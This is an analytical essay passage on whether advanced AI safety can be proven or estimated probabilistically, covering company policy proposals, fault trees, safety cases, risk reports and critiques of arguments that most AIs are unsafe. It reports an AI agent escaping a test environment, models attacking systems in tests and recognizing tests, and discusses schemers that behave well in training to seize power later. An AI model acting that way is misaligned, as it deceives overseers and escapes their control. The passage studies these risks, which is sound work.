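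Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They write that when an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, and that this had "a real competitive cost". They also warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, so a proof of alignment might not satisfy them. But Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't, so a company could accept the whole proposal and continue as before.

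Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, rejects the standard of zero risk, writing that nobody can reduce risks to "precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. The essay proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Governments could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

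Amodei opposes a general pause, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This nearly reverses Russell's burden of proof, under which a company that doesn't know whether its AI is safe has to wait. Anthropic would continue despite that uncertainty, although the proposed laws would require it to produce evidence about each new model.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project supports the assessments and outside evaluators but argues that the plan doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so will probably need an international agreement. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.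 Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal, resuming as slowly as possible if China refused.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, makes the opposite criticism. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the big companies from competition (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Large companies can afford the fixed costs of assessments, but makers of small custom models can't. A rule covering only the most powerful models would mostly avoid this problem, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

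The companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September. By the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws, so companies were deciding for themselves how much evidence of safety was enough.

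## The view that probability estimates can take the place of proof

Even if nobody can prove that advanced AI is safe, there might be good evidence that the chance of disaster is very small. Yampolskiy has accepted that this is possible. In their survey of impossibility theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that proofs of 100% safety "cannot ever be obtained" but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They ask how strong a guarantee would be enough, and say the question resembles Pascal's wager.

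Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the reward for believers would be infinite. By similar reasoning, any risk of extinction would be unacceptable if the loss were infinite. If the loss is finite, however large, some risks are small enough to accept. A proof can then be replaced by probabilistic assurance, which is evidence and argument that the chance of serious harm lies below a stated level.

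Engineers have three main ways to provide evidence that a system is safe. They can prove a limit on the probability of harm, calculate that probability from the steps that lead to an accident, or write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Why probability alone doesn't avoid the theorems

No method can estimate, for every program, the probability that it will do something forbidden and always be within 10 percentage points of the truth. An ordinary program with a fixed input either does the forbidden thing or doesn't, so the true probability is 100% or 0%, and an estimate that accurate would show which. Such a method would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

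A checker that flips coins doesn't help either. If it gave the right answer at least two-thirds of the time on every program it checked, an ordinary program could always find the right answer without flipping coins, by working through the possible flips, adding up the probability of each answer and stopping when one passed 50%.

The theorems apply to methods that must work on every program. An engineer can instead assess one system in one use and accept some chance of being wrong.

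An engineer who relies on probability estimates instead of proof has to assume something about the world. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all methods of learning from experience do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. A method can do better only if the world has some structure and the method's assumptions fit it. They add that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, so nobody can prove that the assumptions fit.

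### A proved limit on the probability of harm

Guaranteed safe AI is an approach in which people write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is correct, the AI meets the specification. The specification can set the maximum probability of harm above zero.

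For example, suppose an AI runs a virus laboratory with a two-door airlock, and harm means that both doors are open at once. The AI can only request that a door be opened. A simple controller opens it only if both sensors on the other door read "closed", and accepts at most a million requests a year. According to the world model, a sensor on an open door wrongly reads "closed" at most once in a million readings, whatever the other sensor reads and whatever the AI does. Each request therefore has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of leaving both doors open. The chance of this happening in a year is at most a million times that, or one in a million.

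The controller works no matter how the AI changes, like a filter around a self-modifying AI. The engineers have to analyze only the controller, which has a few states.

But the world model may be wrong. If damp air makes both sensors give false readings at once on one request in a billion, the risk could be as high as 0.1% a year, a thousand times the proved limit, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification may also miss the real danger. A virus could leave the building on a researcher's glove, or the AI could email the virus's genome to someone with another laboratory.

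Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has funded work on this approach since 2024. It planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would reduce the risks from other AI agents, and to develop quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It hoped this would persuade countries to allow powerful AI only with such gatekeepers in place.

The plan has changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple described canceling a competition to fund a team that would have developed specialized AI for the job. General models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, now the program's director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the program had moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for writing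 and checking proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program aims to make society more resilient instead. It is starting with cybersecurity, where one early idea was a firewall, proven correct, to protect power grids and water systems. The program will end in late 2027.

ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, not because anyone found a mathematical obstacle. Proofs about well-defined software work well. Ammann cites an American defense program that put formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by testers. AI should make such proofs much easier to produce. Finding a proof is hard, but a small, trusted program can check it, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it.

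Specifying what a firewall must do is much easier than specifying that an AI must never contribute to a disaster. As AI takes over the work of proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. Secure power grids would make the world harder for a hostile AI to attack, but they wouldn't prove that the AI isn't hostile.

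### Calculating the chance of an accident

Nuclear engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment since the 1970s to break an accident into steps. They often draw a fault tree, with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching below. If an accident requires several conditions at once, they multiply the probabilities, as Cappelen and colleagues did for their four layers of safety. If any one of several causes is enough, they add the probabilities and subtract the overlap.

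Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself into a superintelligence, gains the power to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe. For the catastrophe to happen, six conditions must all hold. They considered the probabilities too uncertain to estimate without much more research, so the numbers in this table are made up to show how the method works.

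| Condition | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Somebody builds an AI that can improve itself this far | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Containment fails | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Nothing deters the AI | 80% | 90% | 100% |
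| **All six** | **3%** | **9%** | **22%** |

The low and high estimates in each row are only 20 percentage points apart, but the high total is about seven times the low one. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many similar pumps. There are no records of superintelligences, so the numbers have to come from expert judgment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using structured questions, checking the experts' calibration, and reporting the uncertainty along with the answer. Estimates made this way are still guesses, though they reflect the experts' uncertainty more accurately.

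A fault tree can also leave out a path to disaster. This one doesn't include terrorists using an AI to design a virus, because in that case the AI never takes control. If that path has a separate 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the middle total rises from 9% to about 14%.

The definition of harm makes an even bigger difference. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that a superintelligence with the power to dominate the world is not in itself a catastrophe. If it counts as one, the last three conditions no longer matter, and the middle total rises to 28%.

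The tree can help people decide what to do even if nobody trusts the total. Halving the chance that containment fails reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals, whatever the other numbers are. A government could therefore compare the two projects by cost without settling whether the risk is 3% or 22%, and without a method that can predict what every program will do.

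### Arguing that a system is safe enough

After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore oil and gas installation. The operator has to explain why the installation is safe enough, and the regulator can reject the argument. A safety case may include proofs and risk calculations, as well as test results, records of past incidents and descriptions of procedures.

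A safety case for an office calendar assistant might claim that it won't seriously harm anyone at one company over the next year. The developer could support this with four smaller claims:

- The assistant can read and change only calendars, as its permission settings show.
- It rarely shows a private appointment to the wrong person, as a trial at the company found.
- Staff notice and report such mistakes within a day, as they did when the developer planted some.
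- The developer can switch the assistant off within minutes, and has practiced doing so.

The argument applies only to this assistant in this office. If the company also lets it send emails, the first claim is false and the developer has to write a new case.

Suppose the argument needs all four claims, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. The doubts could add up to 20%, so the reviewer's confidence in the whole argument could be as low as 80%. The chance of serious harm may be lower than 20%, because the assistant may be harmless even if one of the claims is false. Confidence of 80% may be enough for a calendar assistant. But if a flawed argument about an AI in a virus laboratory meant even a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the 20% doubt alone would contribute a risk of one in 5,000.

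Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because writing a safety case doesn't involve trying to list every path to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They suggest building the risk model first and using it as evidence in the safety case.

### How AI companies argue that the risk is acceptable

Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measured only what models could do. They object that an ability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and what obstacles they face.

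OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, starts from this kind of measurement. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model at this level. The company can use such a threshold to decide when to add protection, but not to estimate how much risk remains afterwards.

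According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That figure is useful, but it doesn't give the probability of harm. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model can do in that time and on how long it takes someone to notice the problem and give the instruction.

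Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is closer to a safety case. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims and states how likely most of them are in words. One claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the second claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each kind alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

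Several weaker judgments can reasonably add up to "very unlikely", but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 20%, and each of four independent pieces of evidence cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were. The chance falls to about 0.1%. But if a misaligned model would produce all four by recognizing tests and behaving well during them, together they may be worth no more than one, which would leave the chance at about 6%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

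Anthropic also claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it hasn't missed any important path to disaster. A missed path would be the same problem as the missing branch in a fault tree, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle whether there is one. The report includes a review by Claude, but a Claude model is hardly an independent reviewer of Anthropic's claims about its models.

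A probability estimate can also be wrong because it rests on a false assumption about safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against bioweapon requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that it had downgraded its February verdict. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests when it is on, but is off for 5% of traffic, about 6% of dangerous requests get through, assuming they are spread evenly. A calculation that assumed the filter was always on would underestimate that share by a factor of about six.

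Anthropic has also raised its rating of another risk, that models will tamper with an organization's systems or decisions. The rating went from "very low" to "low" after its models attacked computer systems during tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It is good that Anthropic changed the rating in response to evidence, but the labels don't show whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold, or whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million. That last difference matters enormously if the harm is extinction. Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10% over ten years, which CBS News reported, is at least clear enough for others to dispute.

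One compromise is for an AI company to say it believes a risk is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, instead of giving an exact figure. Touzet and colleagues point to the British government's National Risk Register, which similarly sorts dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks into bands of likelihood and impact.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's report. For the section on AI that automates AI research, it saw a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So an outside reviewer can accept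 a company's overall rating and still doubt that the company noticed a warning sign in time.

The check on the misalignment section was weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and they call their work "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who rely only on a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't check whether the evidence is accurate or what the company left out. Anthropic could also veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers would have more reason for confidence if the company had no veto.

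Reviewers may soon see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

Better access will help reviewers judge how large the risk is, but not how much risk the public should accept. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately make such decisions. Until it does, a company can call its risk acceptable without an agreed definition of the term.

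### Numerical limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require any failure of an aircraft's systems that would cause a catastrophic crash to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody could test an aircraft for long enough to confirm this directly, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts.

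The one-in-a-billion limit comes from past accidents. Serious accidents used to happen about once every million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures, which gives one in a billion for each. So even this limit depends on a guess about how many such failures are possible, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to derive a similar one.

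Aviation engineers don't use failure probabilities for mistakes in software, because regulators have never accepted that anyone can reliably put a failure rate on bugs. Regulators instead require stricter development and testing for software that could cause a crash. They also don't let any single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Since AI models are software, the aviation safety practices most relevant to them are those that don't use probabilities.

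Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they examined (aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) use probabilities for most risks and firm guarantees for events considered unacceptable. The researchers want the same for AI, with probability estimates supplementing proof rather than fully replacing it. Firm guarantees are hard to give for AI because developers train models on data instead of designing them part by part. They therefore call for research into AI whose safety people can verify.

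Commercial nuclear reactors worldwide have had severe core damage more often than the American regulator's goal would allow. The goal is for each reactor to have less than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of serious core damage. This is much looser than the meltdown limits that Russell has cited, partly because a strong containment building should keep most of the radiation inside even if the core melts. At least five reactors have had severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 a year, or 2.5 times the American goal, though the comparison is rough because only one of the five was American. The three at Fukushima failed together when a single tsunami knocked out their power. A calculation that treated the reactors as independent would have made this look almost impossible.

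A failure limit copied from another industry wouldn't work for AI. Even a limit of one in a billion per hour would allow a system that runs all year a one-in-114,000 chance of catastrophic failure in that year. That amounts to less than one expected death in 500 years of continuous flight for an aircraft with 200 people on board, but about 70,000 expected deaths every year for an AI that could kill eight billion people.

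## How large a share of systems and situations is unsafe

Because there is no record of AI catastrophes, some writers try to estimate the danger mathematically. They argue that the great majority of cases are unsafe, which would mean that an AI without a safety proof is probably dangerous.

The claim could be about the share of systems that are unsafe or the share of situations in which they act unsafely, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a company makes 100 versions of its calendar assistant, and each acts unsafely in one situation in a million (0.0001%). If "safe" means never acting unsafely, all 100 versions are unsafe.

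### Undecidable problems that are mostly easy

No algorithm solves the halting problem for every program, but one may still solve it for most programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proved this for one standard kind of Turing machine. Its tape has a first cell on the left and continues forever to the right. A head moves along the tape one cell at a time, reading and writing 0s and 1s. If it moves left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation ends.

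If the machine's instructions are chosen at random, it is equally likely to move left or right whenever it enters a state for the first time. Half of all programs fall off the tape on the first step. If a program has so many states that it rarely returns to an earlier one, its chance of falling off is about 69% within five steps and 99% within about 6,400. As the number of states grows, the share of programs that fall off before repeating a state approaches 100%. An algorithm can recognize these programs by running each one for no more steps than it has states.

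Suppose a program performs a forbidden action when it halts, as in Pérez-Acle's proof. The share of unsafe programs then depends on whether a Turing machine counts as halting when its head falls off the end of its tape, though safety is undecidable under either convention. Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count this as halting, and under their convention the share approaches zero as programs get larger. If it does count, the share approaches 100%.

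The proof relies on the tape having an edge, so it fails for machines whose tape is infinite in both directions. In 2015 mathematicians still didn't know whether the result holds for those machines. Even on them, about 13.5% of large programs contain no instruction to halt, so it is easy to tell that they will run forever. Hamkins and Miasnikov add that the answer can depend on how people count programs. The vast majority of C++ files contain errors that keep them from running, so if all of them count as programs, almost every program does nothing.

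In some programming languages, hard cases can't be rare. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) studies languages where switching to another language never shortens a program by more than a fixed number of bits. In such a language, every algorithm for the halting problem gives a wrong answer or no answer for a share of programs that doesn't shrink to zero as programs get longer.

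To see why, let H be the number of programs of up to n bits that eventually halt. Anyone who knew H could run all programs of up to n bits at once, wait until H of them had halted, and conclude that the rest never would. They could then pick a string that none of the programs had produced. If H had a description much shorter than n bits, this procedure would be a program of fewer than n bits that produces that string, which is a contradiction. But an algorithm that was wrong about only one program in 2<sup>d</sup> would give a close estimate of H, and about n − d more bits would be enough to correct it. So d can't keep growing as n grows, and the share of errors can't approach zero.

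Even this result is about how often a checker fails, not how often programs are unsafe. In the same languages, the share of programs that halt does not approach any fixed value as programs get longer.

An undecidable problem can also be built with any share of unsafe cases. The survey *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (2016) describes a construction that numbers the cases 1, 2, 3 and so on, puts the hard questions at the powers of two, and gives every other number an easy answer. Only 20 of the first million numbers are powers of two, but the whole problem is as undecidable as before. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls such problems "almost decidable". Nearly every case is safe if the easy cases are all safe, almost none are if the easy cases are all unsafe, and a mixture can give any share in between. We therefore can't infer how common unsafe systems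 are from the fact that safety is undecidable.

### Safe policies and measure zero

Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) tries to supply the missing share by arguing that the set of safe policies has measure zero. A policy is a rule that gives an output for each input, and a neural network's policy depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Measure generalizes length, area and volume. A line drawn across a sheet of paper has measure zero because it has no area. A point chosen at random on the sheet has zero probability of landing on the line, even though the line contains infinitely many points.

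Yao calls a policy perfectly safe only if it does no harm on any possible input. By this standard, all 100 versions of the calendar assistant are unsafe. Yao defends the standard by arguing that a powerful AI would seek out the rare inputs that let it do harm. That might be true, but it is a separate premise about which situations arise.

Yao's proof has an error even if one accepts the standard. Yao requires a network to have a minimum safety margin, defined as the distance between its inputs and the boundary where its behavior changes. A small change to the weights can reduce the margin, so Yao concludes that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one. But this holds only for networks that barely meet the requirement. Suppose the required margin is 1 and a network has a margin of 2. Yao accepts that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so every network with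 nearly the same weights also has a margin above 1. Together these networks fill a region with positive volume, so the safe set doesn't have measure zero, although Yao is right that the boundary between safe and unsafe networks has no volume.

Even if the safe set did have measure zero, training might reach it, because each step changes the weights to reduce some measure of error rather than picking them at random. Similarly, a marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the lowest point, although a single point has no area. Whether training leads to safety depends on which behavior lowers the error.

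Yao has a separate theorem that a training path will almost never meet the safe set, but it assumes what it needs to prove. Its axioms include that the safe set is extremely thin and that training paths avoid sets that thin. Yao justifies the second axiom with a mathematical result about typical curves. Two threads tossed into a room will almost never touch, but someone can easily make them touch on purpose, and in the same way the result about typical curves doesn't rule out that developers could steer training into the safe set.

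Real developers will tolerate some errors, so it matters more whether policies with a low failure rate are also rare. Yao argues that they too have measure zero, whatever rate people tolerate. This relies on several further conditions, including that the original argument never uses the fact that the tolerated error was zero. The proof also gets a step backwards, because it treats the policies that meet a looser error limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. The conclusion can't be right anyway, because every policy meets an error limit of 100%, and the set of all policies can't have measure zero.

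Yao's own experiment contradicts the result. Yao drew 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies had measure zero, the expected number would be zero, yet Yao presents this finding as support for the theorem. A developer who tested 1,000 policies drawn the same way would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one with a hazard probability below 1%.

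Yao also considers a system that answers yes or no to each of 16 possible inputs. It has 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible policies, and Yao assumes that exactly one is safe. But for many inputs both answers may be harmless. The table shows how the share of safe policies changes with the number of inputs for which one of the two answers is dangerous.

| Inputs with a dangerous answer, out of 16 | Safe policies | Share of all policies |
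|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 50% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 6.25% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1 | 0.0015% |

Yao's figure is in the last row, where every question the system can receive is a trap, but most questions a calendar assistant can receive aren't traps. A real AI has far more possible inputs, so a random policy would almost certainly get some dangerous ones wrong. It would also give nonsensical answers to nearly everything else, so no company would sell it.

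Yao is right that very low failure rates can matter. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days. But Yao calls each of these failures a "catastrophic failure", which assumes that all of them are disasters.

### Two meanings of "catastrophe"

Mathematicians use "catastrophe" to mean a sudden change in behavior caused by a small change in conditions, as when a beam buckles under a slightly heavier load. The change doesn't have to harm anyone. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) starts from a similar meaning and concludes that aligned AI is impossible.

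Many neural networks consist of neurons whose output has a kink. Imagine a network with a single neuron that controls a heater. It subtracts the room's temperature from 18 °C and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. At 15 °C, the heater runs at 3 units of power. As the room warms, the power falls in a straight line to zero at 18 °C and then stays there, so its graph has a kink at 18 °C. Yao counts inputs close to the kink as catastrophic. But the heater runs at only 0.1 units at 17.9 °C and is off at 18.1 °C, and nobody in the room would notice the difference.

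Networks with more neurons have more kinks, so more of their possible inputs are close to a kink. For a network with 100 neurons and two inputs, Yao calculates that about 43% of the input space is "catastrophically unstable". Under a stricter standard, Yao's formula gives a maximum safe size of 0.000028 neurons. The heater's network has one neuron, about 35,000 times this limit. Because the limit rules out even the simplest possible network, it can't be used to distinguish dangerous AI from harmless AI.

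These kinks don't determine what an AI will try to do or whether it will hurt anyone, yet Yao draws sweeping conclusions about alignment from them. For example, Yao argues that any AI capable of solving the alignment problem must have a dense set of catastrophes and must therefore be unaligned.

Sharp changes can be dangerous. If a slight change in a camera image makes a self-driving car accelerate instead of braking, someone may die. Yao points to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, as evidence that networks are full of such weaknesses. But a sharp change can also keep people safe. The airlock controller in the virus laboratory blocks a door from opening as soon as one sensor reading changes. If it responded more gradually, both doors might open at the same time.

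Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, because the inputs people normally use make up a small part of all possible inputs. But a network's failure rate on random inputs can be very different from its failure rate on the inputs people use. Nearly all possible images look like television static, so a network could behave erratically on almost all of them and still recognize nearly every photograph that people show it.

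### The counting argument

A better argument that most possible AIs are dangerous is about their goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses "schemers", AIs that behave well during training because they want to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, since good behavior in training would help it survive to pursue that goal. A non-schemer needs a much more specific goal to do equally well in training. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well, so one might expect training to produce a schemer.

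Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and gives more weight to a weaker one: if training could produce a schemer in many ways, people should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that other researchers trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems involving two numbers of up to four digits. The number of possible sets of answers to all 100 million problems that match the training examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these sets are wrong on nearly every new problem, yet the network learned to add.

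In another experiment Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to do well on the training examples but badly on new ones, and the classifiers did little better than chance on new images. Ordinary training produced a classifier that got 98.5% right, even though many bad networks had similar weights. Training is evidently very different from drawing at random from all the functions that fit the examples.

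Counting also requires a decision about what to count. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), a post on an online forum, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random line across the circle. How likely is the part of the line inside the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if you draw the line through two random points on the circle, 1/2 if you draw it at a random distance from the center, and 1/4 if you choose a random point inside the circle as the middle of that part. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the line. Similarly, thechance that "a random AI" is unsafe is undefined until someone specifies how the AI is chosen.

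Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that they should have counted networks instead of functions. A simple rule uses little of a network's capacity and leaves the rest free to vary, so many different networks follow the same rule. For example, suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory. If the rule for addition takes up 200 bits, the other 800 can have any values, so 2<sup>800</sup> networks add correctly. If memorizing the training examples takes 700 bits, only 2<sup>300</sup> networks do that. Counting networks therefore predicts that training will find the rule.

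Byrnes argues that bad goals still outnumber good ones in this corrected count. An AI that understands its situation will give good answers in training whatever its goal is, because that is the best way to protect the goal. Training then does not select for one goal over another, and the part of the network that stores the goal could contain almost anything. If a good goal requires 20 particular bits, only about one setting in a million has them.

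This is a much stronger argument than the original, and it exposes a weakness in the comparison with arithmetic. Developers can detect a network that has only memorized its examples by giving it new problems, but a schemer would pass that test too.

But the corrected argument works only if an AI stores its goal separately from its skills and learns to deceive its trainers before training has shaped what it wants. Belrose and Pope doubt the first assumption. They argue that separating goals from skills is inefficient, and that an AI's goals are just patterns in its behavior, learned along with everything else. Byrnes also accepts that deception takes extra computation, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but he thinks this may make very little difference.

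Other critics say that the possibilities have to be weighted somehow, and that almost any reasonable weighting makes friendly goals rare. *counting arguments in ai safety* responds with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet most such animals on Earth have legs, because evolution favored legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to design training that favors AIs that don't kill people, and we can't find out by counting possible minds.

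One commenter on that post guessed, purely for illustration, that a random superintelligent network would have about a one in 10<sup>9999</sup> chance of being friendly, but estimated about 50% after taking training into account. Although the commenter didn't intend to show this, the number of possible networks that are unsafe may matter far less than how a network is trained.

An experiment mentioned in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay gives some evidence for each side. Researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. It learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games fixed the problem. So training can instill the wrong goal, but a small change to the examples can be enough to correct it. But the AI didn't know it was in training, so the experiment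 doesn't show whether the same remedy would work on a schemer.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument doesn't justify such a low number, because refuting one argument for a danger doesn't show that the danger is tiny. They also argue that scheming requires long chains of reasoning that are hard to carry out in a network. That argument was more persuasive in early 2024 than it is now that models can work through long problems step by step.

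The comparison with arithmetic doesn't refute Carlsmith's weaker argument. Before researchers had trained large networks, it was reasonable to worry that such networks would only memorize their training examples. Experiments showed that this worry was mostly wrong. The worry about scheming may also turn out to be mostly wrong, but researchers would need similar evidence about AIs capable of scheming to show this.

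### Measuring the share in trained systems

Researchers can estimate how common a type of network is without checking every possible network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a method for estimating the chance that randomly chosen weights would behave nearly the same as a particular trained network. The method was tested on Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. Given an honest model and a schemer that did equally well in training, researchers could use a method like this to compare how much of the space of possible weights each type takes up.

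If schemers took up far more of the space than honest models, the counting argument would be stronger, but only to the extent that training favors whatever takes up the most space. To make the comparison, researchers would also need a schemer and an honest model that they could tell apart.

A more direct approach would be to train many models the way companies do, with different starting weights and somewhat different data, and count how many have dangerous goals. Since a schemer would try to pass the tests, researchers would first have to check that they could catch one. They could train 100 models to scheme, hide them among ordinary models, and ask investigators to find them. If the investigators found 95 of the 100 and no schemers among the ordinary models, schemers would probably be rare under that kind of training. If they found only five, finding none among the ordinary models would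 be very weak evidence that schemers are rare. Even the first result would leave some doubt, because models trained to scheme may be easier to catch than models that start scheming on their own.

The share of unsafe situations is easier to measure. A company could take a random sample of its AI's actions at work and have people judge how harmful each one was. It would have to count minor mistakes separately from dangerous ones. The sample would also have to come from the kind of work the forecast is about, because an AI might fail far less often in offices than in laboratories.

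Current models evidently don't act unsafely in most ordinary situations, or few people would pay for them. The unsafe share isn't zero, since Anthropic's models have attacked computer systems during tests. But a low failure rate is much less reassuring if the AI might be a schemer that would try to seize power only when confident of success. If such an opportunity arose in one situation in a billion, the AI could behave perfectly in a sample of a million situations and still be extremely dangerous.

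## Whether failures occur at random or are sought out

A failure rate measures how often a system fails in situations as they ordinarily arise. If someone chooses situations to cause a failure, even a system with a very low failure rate can fail quickly.

If a system acts unsafely in one in a million situations, someone who makes 20 ordinary requests a day has about a 0.7% chance of encountering a failure in a year. But a program that sends 1,000 random requests a second would reach a million in about 17 minutes and have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure (1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>).

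This search is blind, so it wastes tries by repeating some requests. A searcher with some idea where to look needs fewer tries. Suppose the searcher knows that all the failures lie in a particular 0.1% of the situations. The failure rate there is one in 1,000, so the search needs only a thousandth as many tries. In the extreme case, each try reveals which half of the remaining situations contains the failure, and twenty tries are enough to find one unsafe situation among a million.

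| Who chooses the situations | Tries | Chance of at least one failure |
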